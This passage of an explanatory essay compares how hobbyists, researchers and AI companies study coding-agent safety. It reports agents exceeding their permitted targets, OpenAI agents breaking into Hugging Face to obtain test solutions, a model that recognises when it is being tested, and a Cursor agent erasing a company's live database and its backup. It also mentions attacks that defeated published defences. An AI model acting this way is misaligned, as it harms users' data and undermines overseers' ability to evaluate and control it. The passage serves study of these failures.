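Researchers' results have a different weakness in that they go out of date quickly. The survey's zero for intent checking was outdated within months. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anyone who chose safeguards based on the older model's result would be preparing for a problem the newer model didn't show, at least in that test.

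Even the newer result is hard to interpret. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, Astra often recognises when someone is testing it, and Apollo Research found that this made its own tests of the model less informative. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the model behaves well in tests. Hobbyists seldom face this problem because their agents are doing real work, but they have far fewer runs to learn from.

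Practitioners can respond within hours. On 24 March 2026, the day Anthropic released the preview of auto mode, Willison wrote that he was "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI". He noticed that the default settings let the agent install any package a project listed, which wouldn't protect anyone from a compromised package like the one that had come to light that morning. On 14 August, the day auto mode became the default, Hightower (2026) warned teams that any safety policy in which a developer approves every action no longer described what happened.

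Both comments were useful, and neither needed an experiment, because both were about what the product was designed to do. Only testing can show whether auto mode actually blocks dangerous commands. Academics can sometimes test quickly too. Qu and colleagues cite a stress test of auto mode that other researchers published in April, within weeks of the preview.

The investigation at OpenAI shows what the slower approach adds. OpenAI first said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test, The Decoder reported in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. According to METR (2026), the investigators first worked from incomplete records, and OpenAI gave them a larger set of transcripts in mid-August after they pointed this out.

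An agent's motive hardly matters to someone who only wants to contain it, but it matters to people who train models, because an agent preoccupied with its score may have learned that from its training. METR therefore wants AI companies to log incidents like this and investigate how the motives arose. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger of 118 failures is a home-made version of such a log, but its purpose was to find a fix for each failure. Hobbyists have no access to the training, so they would gain little from investigating the motives too.

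Hobbyists also have a good reason to distrust general results. If the same model can overstep in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another, a published rate may be a poor guide to a particular home setup. Owners can learn more from a few repeated runs on their own files than from a large benchmark of a different product, as long as they don't mistake a few successes for proof of safety.

### Where people publish, and what they gain

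Most people who discuss these tools in public are trying to get them to work. In *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) classified a sample of 169 posts about AI from the issue tracker of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's popular code editor. About half (49.1%) were about faults, 20.7% about productivity, and 8.9%, or 15 posts, about security. The security category includes trouble with signing in, so even fewer were about attacks or dangerous actions.

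Issue trackers contain many reports of faults because that is their purpose. Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, looked at more general discussion on Stack Overflow, Reddit and Hacker News. Of 14,253 comments about GitHub Copilot, they identified 383 (2.7%) that raised concerns about security, privacy or trust. The true share is probably higher, because they considered Reddit comments only if they contained one of six words, such as "leak" or "trust".

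The comments end in March 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested code instead of carrying out tasks. Commenters worried about insecure suggestions, the use of public code for training, unclear licences and relying too much on the tool. Security also came up rarely in the newer OpenClaw posts that Akhond and colleagues collected. None of these studies separates hobbyists from professionals. A low share of security posts doesn't show that people don't care about security, because someone whose agent won't start has a more urgent reason to post than someone vaguely worried about prompt injection.

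Academic papers reach few hobbyists and small teams, and they don't always reach other academics. Rashidi sorted 39 papers on the security of coding agents into 17 categories and looked for connections between them. Researchers who build sandboxes and researchers who design permission systems don't test their work against each other's. Neither group retests its defences against known ways of bypassing real denylists.

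Rashidi also found that all the enforcement systems in the review rely on whoever writes the policy to get it right. For hobbyists, this is often the weakest point. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, for example, found that a pattern meant to block one Git command matched the wrong text. The research offers many ways to enforce a rule but much less help for someone who has written a bad one.

Missing citations are weaker evidence of isolation than they appear. Rashidi notes that none of the six papers on permissions cites Qu and colleagues' measurement of unrequested actions, but five of the six came out before it, so their original versions couldn't have cited it. Qu and colleagues could have cited those five papers and didn't, which is stronger evidence. Part of the explanation is that the field is young, with 31 of the 39 papers dating from 2025 or 2026. Rashidi acknowledges that the evidence is indirect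 and that the search may have missed relevant work. The review also leaves out papers mainly about alignment, so it can't show how often security and alignment researchers read each other's work.

Different incentives help keep hobbyists and researchers apart. Rashidi notes that a new defence is easier to publish than a careful comparison of existing ones. Pwn2Own paid out about $1.3 million at its Berlin event, including $40,000 for a single flaw in Codex, but it had no prize for showing that an agent makes mistakes in everyday tasks such as tidying folders. Hobbyists benefit when their agent stops repeating a mistake, and writing up the fix for others is extra work. Companies want customers to get more done. In the article that presents its safety results, Anthropic also advertises that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

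### People and ideas that cross over

Some people work on both sides of the divide. Johann Rehberger publishes attacks on AI products on the blog Embrace the Red. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the blog among its authors' affiliations, alongside Google, Nvidia and three universities. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the academic study that defeated 12 published defences, contributed to Anthropic's article on making auto mode the default.

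Opinions don't divide neatly between bloggers and academics either. Willison, an independent blogger, trusts a sandbox more than a model's judgement, and the academic paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the same position. On this question, their views are closer to each other than to those of the company whose product Willison uses every day.

Some independent developers have adopted researchers' methods. Dhuri registered hypotheses and analysis code before testing rules files, and Kwon fixed a plan in advance and published a result that undercut Kwon's earlier finding. Both used stricter methods than those behind much of the published evidence on agents, including some from companies with far more resources.

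Researchers also learn from users' accidents. Qu and colleagues based each type of task in their benchmark on at least three outside sources, including reports of real incidents. They cite Jer Crane's post describing how a Cursor agent erased the live database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored next to it. The 26 plugins in the UCLA survey include kenryu's command blocker, which began after an agent wiped out hours of work. Hobbyists' experience reaches the literature, but usually as an example of a problem rather than as a tested solution.

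AI companies have designed products around users' habits. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share with hand-written rules allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These figures cover all users, not only hobbyists. Anthropic designed auto mode to add a check for people who had already stopped reading prompts, while keeping the convenience they wanted.

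The companies also respond to failures, but they turn them into tests they can repeat on every new model. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on overeager actions from its employees' real sessions, and OpenAI based its test of whether models exceed their permitted target on the Hugging Face attack. Most hobbyists instead turn an incident into a rule and never test it again. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, who replayed old failures, is an exception.
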